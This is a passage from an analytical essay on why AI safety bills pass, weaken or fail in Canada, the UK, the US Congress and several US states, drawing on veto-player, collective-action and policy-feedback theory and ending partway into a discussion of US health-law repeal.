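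MPs took ten months to approve the bill in principle, and the industry committee began hearings five months later. When the committee started clause-by-clause review in April 2024, it began with the privacy part and stalled over the proposed tribunal, which delayed work on the AI part. In the autumn, a dispute over government documents blocked most business in the House of Commons. On 6 January 2025, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished bills. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) lists the act as having failed in committee.

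One argument for blaming the calendar is that prorogation ended good and bad bills alike, and Trudeau's resignation had nothing to do with AI. He led a minority government, so the opposition parties could outvote his MPs in committee. With another year, the committee might have finished its work.

I think that explanation is incomplete. The bill's defects also seem central, because repairing them took up so much of the available time.

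Committee members spent months on amendments that a clearer draft would not have needed, and bundling the AI part with privacy reform added a second set of disputes. The Liberals won the April 2025 election and could have brought the bill back, but they did not. Canada's first AI minister, Evan Solomon, said he would put less weight on regulation and more on economic benefits. The decision not to revive the bill may reflect these new priorities as much as the bill's faults, but the end of the parliamentary session cannot explain it.

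Canada set up an AI safety institute shortly before Bill C-27 expired. The government has since split the subject up. Its June 2026 measures included a new privacy bill, which succeeds the privacy half of C-27, and a separate bill on chatbots, but the broad AI half has no successor.

Canada's case fits Tsebelis's theory only loosely. He counts a single-party minority government as the sole veto player because it can seek partners on different sides for different bills. Canada's government found partners to approve the bill in principle, but not to get it through committee before time ran out.

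### The United Kingdom: a promise without a bill

In its 2024 manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies that develop the most powerful AI models. It won a large majority that July. The King's Speech, which sets out a government's plans for the parliamentary session, said ministers would seek to establish appropriate legislation, but it did not list an AI bill. In February 2025, *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* still said a draft might appear within months.

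By December 2026 the government had not introduced the promised bill, and the business secretary was arguing against any national AI law. The only measure left is a clause on inspecting and testing AI companies, which ministers proposed in October for the cyber security bill. It could matter a great deal, but it gives powers to ministers rather than imposing the duties on developers that Labour had promised.

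In 2023, Chris Holmes, a Conservative backbencher in the House of Lords, proposed a bill to create a central AI authority. The Lords passed it in May 2024, but it expired when the prime minister called an election. Holmes introduced it again in 2025. Backbenchers' bills rarely pass the Commons unless the government gives them time.

Nobody outside the British government was in a position to block its AI bill, so outside vetoes cannot explain why the bill never appeared. In Tsebelis's theory, a system that can change policy easily does not have to do so. With only one veto player, the outcome depends on what that player wants, and British ministers came to worry more about losing investment and access to new models than about breaking a promise.

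### The American fight over state laws

In Washington, the main dispute has been over how a federal AI law should affect state ones. It began with the ten-year ban on state AI regulation that the House passed in May 2025, which would have overridden state laws without putting much in their place. The ban was part of a type of budget bill that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. Most other bills need 60 of the 100 senators to end debate, so the ban's supporters had found a way around one of the hardest veto points.

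Senate rules limit budget reconciliation bills to budgetary matters, so Ted Cruz rewrote the proposed ban on state AI laws as a condition on federal broadband money. He then negotiated a shorter, five-year version with Marsha Blackburn, a Republican from Tennessee, which had a law protecting musicians from AI imitations. She abandoned the deal within about a day, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Opposition to the ban was weaker than that margin suggests, since Cruz himself voted for removal once he knew he would lose.

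President Trump tried another route in December 2025, signing an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and the Commerce Department to identify the laws it found most burdensome. States with such laws could lose some broadband funding. The order could not override state laws by itself, because that takes a federal statute or a rule made under one, so it also called for a proposal that Congress could pass. In the framework that followed, the White House relied on existing agencies and resisted state laws that it saw as regulating model development, according to K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026).

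On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The 269-page bill would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years and, in exchange, required audits of the leading developers twice a year. PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026) noted that it did not directly cover most companies that merely use AI. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats still rejected the draft within hours, and that unions and consumer advocates also objected. A safety group told Roll Call that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

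Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. It would scale developers' duties to their size and set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports. In a summary, the sponsors presented uniformity as a way to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

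In September, Senate negotiators went further on safety with a draft that would have let the government block unsafe models and given AI companies a duty of care, meaning a legal obligation to take reasonable steps against harm. It would also have overridden state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The next day, Republican senator Josh Hawley and Democratic senator Richard Blumenthal were pressing leaders for a vote on their own bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). On 16 September, advocacy groups ranging from Public Citizen on the left to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies urged Senate leaders to set a strong federal minimum and let states go beyond it, in a letter published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026).

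By early December, the people writing frontier-model bills had largely adopted that position. Hashim and colleagues call this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable.

| Proposal in 2026 | Main safety measures | Stronger state laws | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act (June draft) | Audits of leading developers twice a year | Suspended for three years if they regulate AI development | Tech Times |
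| Senate draft (September) | Duty of care; power to block unsafe models | Overridden | Stan |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Evaluations by independent bodies; power to block models; no binding federal safety standards | Left standing | Hashim and colleagues |
| MONITOR Act | Government approval before release; evaluations by independent bodies | Left standing | Hashim and colleagues |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; binding standards; liability for unintended actions by models | Left standing | Hashim and colleagues |

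The SAFE AI Act would also let the government's AI testing centre limit how fast developers increase their models' capabilities, and require meaningful human oversight of development. That could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the act's measures would start only after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once.

It is the only one of the last three with a formal Republican backer, Celeste Maloy of Utah. She wants outside checks on developers and room for Utah to write its own safeguards, according to a press release from Congresswoman Sara Jacobs's office, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, though Trahan says they are still talking.

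### What preemption buys and what it costs

Combining two issues in one bill can create a majority that neither would have alone. Some legislators care mostly about safety and others about sparing companies from fifty sets of state rules, so each group can accept something it mildly dislikes in exchange for what it wants most.

Suppose 50 senators support federal safety duties, and the bill needs 60 votes. Adding a permanent override of state laws, known as preemption, attracts 18 more senators but drives away 12, which leaves the bill four votes short. A three-year override is worth less to business, so it attracts only 14, but it drives away only four, and the bill reaches 60. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why drafters keep experimenting with the length and scope of preemption. The legislators who care most about AI safety are often the ones who most want to keep state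 laws, so an override can drive away the bill's most committed supporters.

One argument for preemption is that developers train a model once and release it everywhere, so a strict rule in California affects people in Ohio, who had no vote on it. Conflicting state rules can also make companies spend money on paperwork that would do more good spent on testing, and small developers can least afford this. The federal government has the classified information and the specialists needed to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon. Most states have no frontier-model law for preemption to override, so a federal law with real duties could protect their residents better than waiting for fifty legislatures to act. If a federal bill can't win enough Republican votes without preemption, refusing preemption may mean no federal duties at all.

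Opponents answer that the override in this bargain is more certain than the safety duties. An override takes effect on the date set in the law, while safety duties need a regulator with staff, money and finished rules. If a bill like the SAFE AI Act overrode state laws on its first day, developers could face neither state nor federal duties for 18 months. A later president could then leave the regulator unfunded, and the states would still be unable to act. State laws also provide a backup if Congress makes a mistake, and a way to test ideas before applying them nationally. Conservatives such as Maloy object on the separate ground that states should govern themselves.

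Opponents have the better argument against an override of state laws that takes effect before the federal duties do. Their argument is weaker if the override covers only subjects where a federal duty is already in force, and lapses if the government stops enforcing that duty. Such a bill would give companies less certainty than they want, but it would make the override they seek depend on the safety rules working.

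### What the 2026 midterms change

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026. They took seven Senate seats from Republicans to reach at least 54, and the Associated Press estimated they would hold about 255 of the 435 House seats (Mesa, 2026, *What the midterm election results mean for the future of Democrats*). PBS News' *Democrats take control of the Senate after winning key midterm races* (2026) attributes the result to voters' frustration with Trump, so it is not a clear mandate on AI.

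From January 2027 Democrats will chair the committees and decide which bills reach the floor. This change matters a good deal if committees and leaders are what usually stop AI bills. It also makes a stand-alone ban on state AI laws very unlikely, because its supporters would need Democratic leaders to schedule it.

Passing a safety law will still take Republican votes. With 54 senators, Democrats need six Republicans to reach the 60 votes needed to end debate. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take two-thirds of each chamber, which means about 13 Republican senators and 35 Republican House members if everyone votes. Some Democrats may also vote against it. Mesa describes new Democratic members ranging from moderates who won in states Trump carried to candidates backed by the Democratic Socialists of America, and recalls that infighting sank President Biden's main spending plan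 when the party last controlled Congress.

In Tsebelis's terms, divided party control moves the veto players further apart, which should make major laws less likely. AI may be a partial exception, since views on it do not follow party lines closely. The administration has moved towards checking models before release, and Hashim and colleagues write that the MONITOR Act would in effect put the administration's current approach into law. They also report that a White House body has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. Trump could decide that a statute would strengthen this policy, or that he does not need one while he can act alone. Republicans who want uniform national rules now have a reason to offer safety requirements in exchange, and Democrats have less reason than in June to accept a poor deal.

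## How a bill's breadth and industry lobbying shape what passes

The companies that would have to obey an AI law will be the first to contact whoever negotiates it in 2027. How many companies object, and how strongly, depends a lot on how much the bill covers.

### Why opponents organise faster than supporters

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups with a lot at stake often beat large groups whose members each have little to gain or lose. People benefit from a successful campaign whether or not they helped, so each member of a large group is tempted to leave the work to others. In a small group, one member may have enough at stake to pay for the whole campaign.

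Suppose an AI rule is worth $3 a year to each of a state's 10 million residents and costs each of 20 companies $1 million a year. The rule would leave the state $10 million a year better off. But hardly anyone will give up an afternoon for $3, while each company could sensibly pay a lobbyist $100,000 for a fair chance of stopping it. Now suppose legislators extend the rule to five industries with the same costs and benefits. Each resident gains $15 a year, which still isn't worth an afternoon, and 100 companies now have a reason to fight. Hospitals, banks and landlords also know different legislators, so the bill faces opponents at more of its veto points. Adding duties can also add opponents. For example, a clause that makes cloud companies check who is renting their computers gives them a reason to object.

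Taken alone, Olson's theory suggests there should be almost no laws on clean air or car safety. The political scientist James Q. Wilson accounted for such laws by considering whether the benefits, as well as the costs, fall on a few people or many. Each of the four combinations produces a different kind of politics, shown here with AI examples.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
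| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: musicians want control over AI imitations of their voices, and AI companies resist | Entrepreneurial politics: a handful of developers pay for safety measures that protect everyone |
| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: taxpayers subsidise computing for AI start-ups | Majoritarian politics: taxpayers fund a public list of the AI systems that agencies use |

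Frontier safety bills fall into Wilson's category of entrepreneurial politics. He thought such laws could pass if someone organised on the public's behalf, often helped by a scandal, but would face determined opponents throughout.

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued that business power depends on how closely the public is watching. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), he compared fights over corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted while the public ignored the subject, because politicians relied on their expertise and few voters would notice the result. They lost much of this advantage when the subject became front-page news. If he is right, AI companies should do better in late amendments and private negotiations than in votes the public follows closely.

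### California's two attempts

California has come closest to a controlled comparison. The same state senator, Scott Wiener, wrote two bills on frontier models, and both reached the same governor, Gavin Newsom. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 1047, in September 2024 and signed the second, SB 53, in September 2025.

SB 1047 would have placed extensive duties on very few companies, because it applied only to models that took more than 10²⁶ calculations to train, at a cost above $100 million. The version that reached the governor, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required a developer to protect a model against theft, publish a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down completely before starting to train it. Before release, the developer would have had to test whether the model could cause or enable mass casualties or comparable harm, and keep it off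 the market if an unreasonable risk remained. The developer would also have had to undergo yearly independent audits, submit a yearly compliance statement signed by a senior executive, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The bill also covered cloud companies, which would have had to identify customers who rented enough computing power to train such a model and keep records of how they paid. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved changes to the bill's coverage. All this remained after ten major revisions, by the count in *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024).

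Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, gave two main reasons for vetoing the bill. He argued that it could give the public a "false sense of security" by regulating only the largest models, since smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large model, even when no one was using it for anything risky. He did not want to wait for a catastrophe or leave the subject to Washington, and he noted that he had signed over a dozen bills on specific, known AI risks in the previous 30 days. He announced the same day that he had recruited experts to advise the state, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024).

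The experts reported in June 2025, and Wiener built SB 53 on their recommendations. The bill has no release ban, shutdown requirement, audits, duties for cloud providers or board. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for handling catastrophic risks. They must also summarise their risk assessments when they release a model and send the state regular summaries of risks from models they use internally. The bill kept incident reports, whistleblower protection and a plan for a public computing cluster. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) calls the result "very light-touch" because companies must explain whether and how they manage the risks, but the bill sets no standard for how well they must do it.

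SB 53 does not fix the first problem Newsom raised in his veto of SB 1047. It keeps the 10²⁶ compute threshold and excuses developers with lower revenue from most requirements, so a small company with a dangerous model has even fewer duties than under SB 1047. SB 53 differs from the earlier bill mainly in what it would cost the companies it covers. Newsom may have cared more about those costs than his veto message suggests.

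Other things had also changed by 2025. Newsom had an expert report to cite, the models had improved, and President Trump had revoked the federal AI order, which strengthened the case for state action. The two bills also differ in so many ways that nobody can tell which cut led Newsom to sign. The comparison shows only that a bill with fewer duties could become law.

The state Senate's two votes on SB 53 provide a second comparison. The Senate first passed the bill 37–0, when it contained little besides whistleblower protection and the computing cluster. Wiener added the duties on developers in July. Although he had weakened them considerably by the time the bill returned to the Senate in September, the vote was 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

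Late amendments on 5 September weakened the bill. They removed independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust which developers the law covers and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protections. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the purpose was "to address opposition concerns". The committee held its hearing six days after the amendments and warned in its analysis that some advocates may not have had time to update their positions. Culpepper would expect business to do well in these conditions.

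Some of the industry changed its position. Anthropic, the developer of Claude, told Newsom in 2024 that SB 1047's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but did not endorse the bill. It later endorsed SB 53, which it said replaced the earlier bill's "prescriptive technical mandates" with disclosure. The California Chamber of Commerce had welcomed the veto of SB 1047 because it believed the bill "would have stifled AI innovation" (CalChamber, 2024). It offered to drop its opposition to SB 53 if Wiener made further changes. Outright opponents of SB 53 still included two business associations, the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group.

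More than fifty organisations registered support for SB 53, including unions, parents' groups and AI safety organisations. Nine opposed it or wanted changes first. So the public's side did organise, as Wilson thought it could, but the nine got most of the late amendments.

### New York cuts back and Illinois adds

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. It was much closer to SB 1047 than to SB 53, with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, yearly independent audits, and fines of up to $10 million, or $30 million for repeat violations. SB 1047 set its penalties as a percentage of training costs, and they would have come to the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train.

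Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act using a power that lets governors sign a bill on condition that legislators amend it the following year. She opened negotiations with a text almost identical to California's SB 53, as Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) reports. She reportedly threatened a veto if she did not get the California text, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). The reason she gave in her signing memorandum was that the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity," as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

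Legislators won some concessions. Companies must report serious incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. Their frameworks must describe in detail how they "handle" risks, while SB 53 requires only a description of how they "approach" them. A new office in the state's financial regulator can make further rules, and developers help fund it. But the amendments that Hochul signed in March 2026 removed the release ban, the audits and the whistleblower section, and cut the fines by 90%, as Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) sets out. These changes weakened the RAISE Act's duties nine months before those duties begin, so the Act fails the third part of the survival test, which requires duties to remain as strong as when the law passed.

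Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. It uses the same definitions and thresholds as the California and amended New York laws, but adds the yearly independent audits that both had dropped. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the requirements to undergo audits and publish frameworks start only in January 2028, a year after the rest of the law. The auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework, so a company could pass with a weak one.

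| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act, original | RAISE Act, amended | SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on releasing unsafe models | Yes | No | Yes | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes, from 2028 |
| Usual deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Own whistleblower protections | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Maximum penalty (first; repeat) | 10%; 30% of training compute cost | $1 million | $10 million; $30 million | $1 million; $3 million | $1 million; $3 million |
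| Source | California Legislature | California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection | Cooley | Cooley | Davis Wright Tremaine |

Illinois passed an audit requirement largely because the industry was divided. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, describes fierce lobbying against SB 315 by technology companies other than Anthropic and OpenAI. Those two supported the bill. The Daily Herald reported that it passed the Illinois House unanimously and drew only five votes against in the Senate, all from Republicans. OpenAI, which had opposed California's SB 1047 two years earlier, called SB 315 "one of the strongest frontier AI safety laws", as quoted in Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

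A company may support regulation for several reasons at once. In its letter on SB 53, Anthropic argued that the bill would formalise what it and other leading developers already did, and that without a law, competition might tempt them to cut back. Such a rule costs the leading companies little and prevents rivals from saving money by skipping safety work. These companies may also prefer to settle on a mild rule before legislators write a stricter one. These reasons don't make a rule bad, but they do make large developers' support weak evidence that it will change what they do.

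### Whether narrow laws widen later

Supporters of a narrow law often hope to add to it. Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly, argued that the final deal "proved that SB 53 is not the ceiling on AI safety". But once California had passed that mild law, Hochul could offer its text as a reasonable alternative to a strong one, and Bores lost the provisions that went furthest beyond it. Illinois legislators used the California text as a minimum, because they could copy provisions that companies already accepted and concentrate on audits.

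The difference may be mostly due to timing. New York legislators had already passed a strong bill and were defending it against a governor who wanted less. Illinois legislators started from the mild text and had two leading developers on their side. All three state laws let companies comply by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved, but SB 315 protects its added audit requirement by accepting only a standard with audits at least as rigorous.

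How far a state will widen its own law will become clearer from 2027, when California's technology department must start advising the legislature every year on which models and developers the law should cover. The department cannot change the definitions itself. New York's new office can consider additional reporting requirements without waiting for the legislature, so New York's law is easier to widen.

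Narrow laws also spread to other states. In 2025 only California and New York, both under Democratic control, passed laws on companion chatbots, which simulate friends or partners. In 2026 six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed similar laws, according to Tech Policy Press' *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026* (2026). Frontier safety laws have not crossed party lines like this. *Why AI policy thrives in some states and fades in others* (Denford, Dawson and colleagues, 2026) names six states with relatively young populations, high incomes and Democratic control that introduce many AI bills. California, New York and Illinois are three of the six, so frontier safety laws may have passed first in the states most likely to adopt them.

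### Which state bills pass

The frontier bills differ in how much they require of a few companies, while a framework statute is broad because it covers many industries. The California comparison provides little evidence about that second kind of breadth, but other states provide some. In March 2025 Virginia's governor vetoed a bill on high-risk AI in hiring, lending and other major decisions. A Texas legislator proposed a similarly broad bill, then replaced it with one aimed mainly at deliberate misuse and at government agencies, which passed. Colorado passed a broad law but replaced it before its main duties took effect. In Illinois, Didech's *HB4705* would have set rules for both frontier developers and large chatbot providers, including child protection plans. SB 315, the law he later helped to pass, covers only frontier developers.

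These examples all suggest that narrow bills pass more easily, but it is easy to choose examples that fit a conclusion. *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a Brookings study by Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026), covers a larger set of 386 bills from all fifty states as they stood on 20 October 2025. It sorts about 20 categories of bill into three themes. Of the 114 bills on responsible governance, which mostly set up structures to oversee government's own operations, 44 had passed, or 38.6 percent. The pass rate was 15.5 percent for bills on transparency and trust, and lower still for bills protecting individuals.

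This is roughly what Wilson's table would predict. A rule for government agencies spreads its costs over taxpayers, while a rule about AI in health insurance puts them on insurers, who will object. For example, few companies have any reason to lobby against a law like the one New York passed in 2025, which, as the Cato Institute notes, makes state agencies publish details of their automated decision tools.

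Transparency and governance bills differ much more in how often they reach a final result than in what that result is. Most of the bills had neither passed nor failed. About 80 percent of the transparency bills were still active, compared with 56 percent of the governance bills. Among bills with a final result, 44 of 50 governance bills (88 percent) and about 78 percent of transparency bills had passed. This pattern fits Khan and colleagues' finding on committees.

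The pass rates also depend on when researchers count and which bills they include. An earlier article in the series, Brookings' *How different states are approaching AI* (2025), found that 22 of 260 measures (8 percent) had passed by late June. By October, if each bill belongs to only one theme, at least 66 of 386 (17 percent) had passed. The Cato Institute's rate of about one in ten comes from a much longer list, whose adopted measures include a New Jersey resolution that only urges AI companies to make voluntary commitments.

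Denford and colleagues then studied which states pass bills, using qualitative comparative analysis, a method for finding combinations of traits shared by cases with the same outcome. The six traits were income, success in reducing poverty, workforce skills, business conditions, the governor's party and the way the state usually votes. Bills tended not to pass in states with weak business conditions or a less skilled workforce, where legislators may lack experts to consult. They also tended not to pass in rich, Democratic-leaning states. The researchers suggest that strong technology industries in those states persuade legislators to slow bills down, and that legislators in highly educated states write more ambitious bills, which attract more opponents.

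These explanations are plausible, but the study doesn't test them because it didn't measure lobbying or how ambitious each bill was. It is therefore better evidence about which subjects move through legislatures than about why. Six traits, each either present or absent, also make 64 possible combinations, more than there are states, so some combinations must rest on one or two states and others on none.

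### What the industry and its critics spend

OpenSecrets, a research group that compiles mandatory US federal lobbying reports, counted 458 companies lobbying on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024. Over the same period, OpenAI's federal lobbying spending rose from $260,000 to $1.76 million, and Anthropic's from $280,000 to $720,000.

In its lobbying reports, a company gives its total spending and lists the issues it lobbied on, but it doesn't have to divide the money between them, so nobody can work out what a firm like Microsoft spends on AI alone. It also doesn't have to disclose whether it supported or opposed a bill. Counting every dollar as opposition to regulation would be a mistake, since Anthropic supported SB 53 and OpenAI supported an audit rule in Illinois.

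Much more money has gone into elections. Leading the Future, a political committee backed by the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said it raised $125 million in 2025 to support candidates who favour light national rules. Meta set up its own committees for state races. Two former members of Congress, one from each party, founded Public First to support candidates who want AI safeguards. Its target was $50 million, 40 percent of Leading the Future's 2025 total. Anthropic gave it $20 million in February 2026.

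A committee's win-loss record is a poor measure of what its spending achieved. Committees tend to back candidates who would probably win anyway, and a national swing like the one in November 2026 affects every race. Their adverts often don't mention AI, so even a close win decided by their money would be weak evidence of what voters want on AI. The spending may have more effect on sitting legislators, who can see what happens to a colleague who sponsors a strong bill.

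In Brussels, too, companies get most of the meetings with officials. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business influence, counted 97 meetings on AI between senior European Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Industry had 84, civil society groups 12 and academic researchers one. Seven industry meetings for each one with civil society is what Olson would expect when a law's costs fall on a few organisations and its benefits are spread over 450 million people. The count doesn't show what happened in the meetings, however, and officials writing rules for an industry need to talk to it.

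### Does lobbying kill bills?

Because companies choose which bills to fight, comparing heavily lobbied bills with other bills can't show how lobbying affects a bill's chances. For example, if strict bills had a 20 percent chance of passing and mild ones 40 percent, and companies fought only the strict ones, the bills they fought would pass half as often as the others even if lobbying had no effect. If companies instead ignored bills with a 5 percent chance and fought only those with a 60 percent chance, lowering it to 50 percent, the bills they fought would pass ten times as often as the others, even though lobbying had hurt their chances.

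The AI industry seems to spend in response to bills that threaten it. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, two months after New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, and chose the bill's sponsor, Alex Bores, who was by then running for Congress, as its first target. But Governor Hochul might have wanted a weaker law anyway, so the sequence of a strong bill, heavy spending and a weaker law doesn't show that the spending weakened it.

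Studies of lobbying in general suggest that the side with more money doesn't reliably win. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and four colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington over several years. The side with more resources did only slightly better than the other side, and on most of the issues policy didn't change at all. Defending existing policy was a bigger advantage than having more resources, so companies that oppose a new AI law have an advantage even before they spend money on lobbying.

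Changes in a bill's text are better evidence of influence, especially when a document links them to someone's request. SB 53 is the clearest American case because a legislative committee listed the cuts and recorded that they were a response to opponents. This establishes that the objections changed the law, but not that the bill would have failed without the cuts. Wiener may have given up more than he had to.

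The evidence that industry influenced the RAISE Act is slightly weaker, although the bill's text changed even more. Hochul took the new wording from California. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights attributes the loss of the audits to negotiations heavily influenced by industry, and Route Fifty notes that AI developers had already shaped the California text. So the companies could have influenced New York's law partly through their earlier success in California.

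The best record of lobbying over the EU's AI Act comes from documents that *Time* magazine obtained through freedom of information requests and reported in June 2023. In 2022 OpenAI had argued to European officials that general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 were not high-risk in themselves. The version that the European Parliament approved in 2023 omitted earlier wording that would have treated such systems as high-risk by default. Others had wanted this change too, and OpenAI did not get a full exemption, because the final Act set separate duties for general-purpose models. Chun and colleagues also describe open lobbying for exemptions that would help open-source developers such as the French company Mistral. This lobbying came from LAION, a German non-profit that promotes open-source AI, and from the French president, Emmanuel Macron, whose government also had a vote on the Act.

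It is hard to tell how much lobbying contributed to the veto of SB 1047, the best-known AI bill that lobbyists are said to have killed. They failed to stop it in either chamber, and Governor Newsom then vetoed it for reasons that only partly matched theirs. The campaign was also highly public, with famous scientists and national politicians on both sides. Under Culpepper's theory, that much attention should have helped the bill's supporters. Perhaps the attention came from people who work in or write about AI, and most voters, whose opinion Newsom had more reason to fear, never heard of the bill.

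### What the industry is right about

Some of the industry's objections deserve an answer regardless of who paid to raise them. SB 1047's release ban also applied to some modified copies of a model. A company that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can't control what others do to it afterwards, so it would have had to judge before release whether anyone's later changes could make the model dangerous. That could be the right requirement for a model that might help someone build a weapon, but it would burden developers of open models much more than developers of closed ones, and legislators had good reason to consider carefully whether they wanted that.

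Some objections to SB 53 are stronger than others. In a joint letter, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations called its $1 million penalty excessive for a possible paperwork error. But $1 million is the maximum, the amount depends on how serious the violation is, and for a company with $500 million in annual revenue the maximum is 0.2 percent of that revenue. The groups also asked for 60 days to correct a violation before any penalty, which seems reasonable for a missing web page but dangerous for an unreported incident. They also worried that spies and criminals would target the state's store of sensitive summaries of what can go wrong inside AI companies. The law keeps those summaries confidential, but they could still be stolen if the government's servers are badly secured.

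The letter's best point is that a small company can also build a dangerous model. The associations cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example of how much a smaller company can do. Newsom's own experts had warned against thresholds based on a developer's size for the same reason, and the veto message had made a related complaint. Dropping SB 53's revenue threshold and applying the full duties to everyone who trains a powerful enough model would make it a better safety law, but it would also give start-ups and their investors a reason to oppose it.

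## How a law gains or loses supporters after it passes

The groups that fight over a bill can change once it becomes law. Some people start to receive money or protection, companies spend money to comply, and new organisations form to defend or attack the law. Political scientists call a law's effect on later politics "policy feedback". Strong feedback has helped some laws survive governments that wanted to repeal them. Colorado's broad AI law never had time to produce any, and the state repealed it before anyone had to obey it.

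### From a law's terms to later votes

*When Effect Becomes Cause* (Pierson, 1993) explains that a law can change both what people have and what they believe. American pensions for Civil War veterans did both. After Congress made the pensions more generous, veterans organised to demand more. But middle-class reformers came to see the pensions as corrupt patronage, and this view helped hold back other federal social programmes until the 1930s.

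Laws can also lead people into commitments that are expensive to undo. American workers pay for the pensions of people who have already retired. Replacing this system with private savings would require one generation to pay for its parents' retirement as well as its own. Pierson thinks this is partly why President Reagan could not privatise public pensions. Margaret Thatcher could move Britain towards private pensions because the equivalent British scheme had not yet matured.

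Eric Patashnik, a political scientist who studied what happens to major reforms after Congress passes them, told the Niskanen Center that reforms tend to last when they build a coalition with a stake in them, encourage investments that are hard to reverse, and weaken or divide their opponents. Airline deregulation is one of his examples. In 1978 Congress set an end date for the board that had protected airlines from competition, according to Patashnik and Zelizer's *The Struggle to Remake Politics* (2013). Airlines reorganised for a competitive market, and those that could not adapt merged or went out of business. The tax reform of 1986 closed many loopholes but left Congress's procedures for writing tax bills as they were, and lobbyists later won new loopholes.

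Feedback therefore works through a chain of causes:

1. A law's terms determine who gains, who pays and when.
2. People respond by claiming benefits, making investments and forming organisations.
3. Those organisations tell legislators what they would lose if the law changed.
4. Legislators who vote on the law later face different pressures from those who passed it.

The same chain can work against a law. The political scientists Alan Jacobs and Kent Weaver described three ways this happens. A law may impose losses that organised groups did not expect. Politicians may turn voters against a law by stressing what it takes from them, because people tend to mind a loss more than they value an equal gain. New alternatives may appear, which makes the law easier to replace. European support for biofuels, for example, at first united farmers, fuel makers and environmental groups. Some of them turned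 against it as they learned more about its effects on land use and food prices, and the EU cut it back.

Broad laws are especially likely to prompt their opponents to organise. In the early 1970s Congress passed regulatory laws that covered many industries at once. Pierson cites the political scientist David Vogel's finding that these laws made executives more aware of their common interests, so they formed or revived groups representing business as a whole.

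Nobody knows how common any of these effects are. Pierson complained in 1993 that examples of feedback were easy to find but researchers had not worked out when to expect it. Twenty years later, Patashnik and Zelizer quoted a similar complaint that researchers had mostly studied cases where feedback appeared. A group strong enough to get a law passed may also be strong enough to protect it, in which case the law could survive without any feedback.

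### Two American health laws

The Affordable Care Act of 2010, which extended health insurance to millions of Americans, passed with no Republican votes. In 2017 Republicans controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress, and they had promised to repeal the law. The House passed a repeal bill in May. In July the Senate rejected a narrower version 51 to 49, with three Republicans voting against it.

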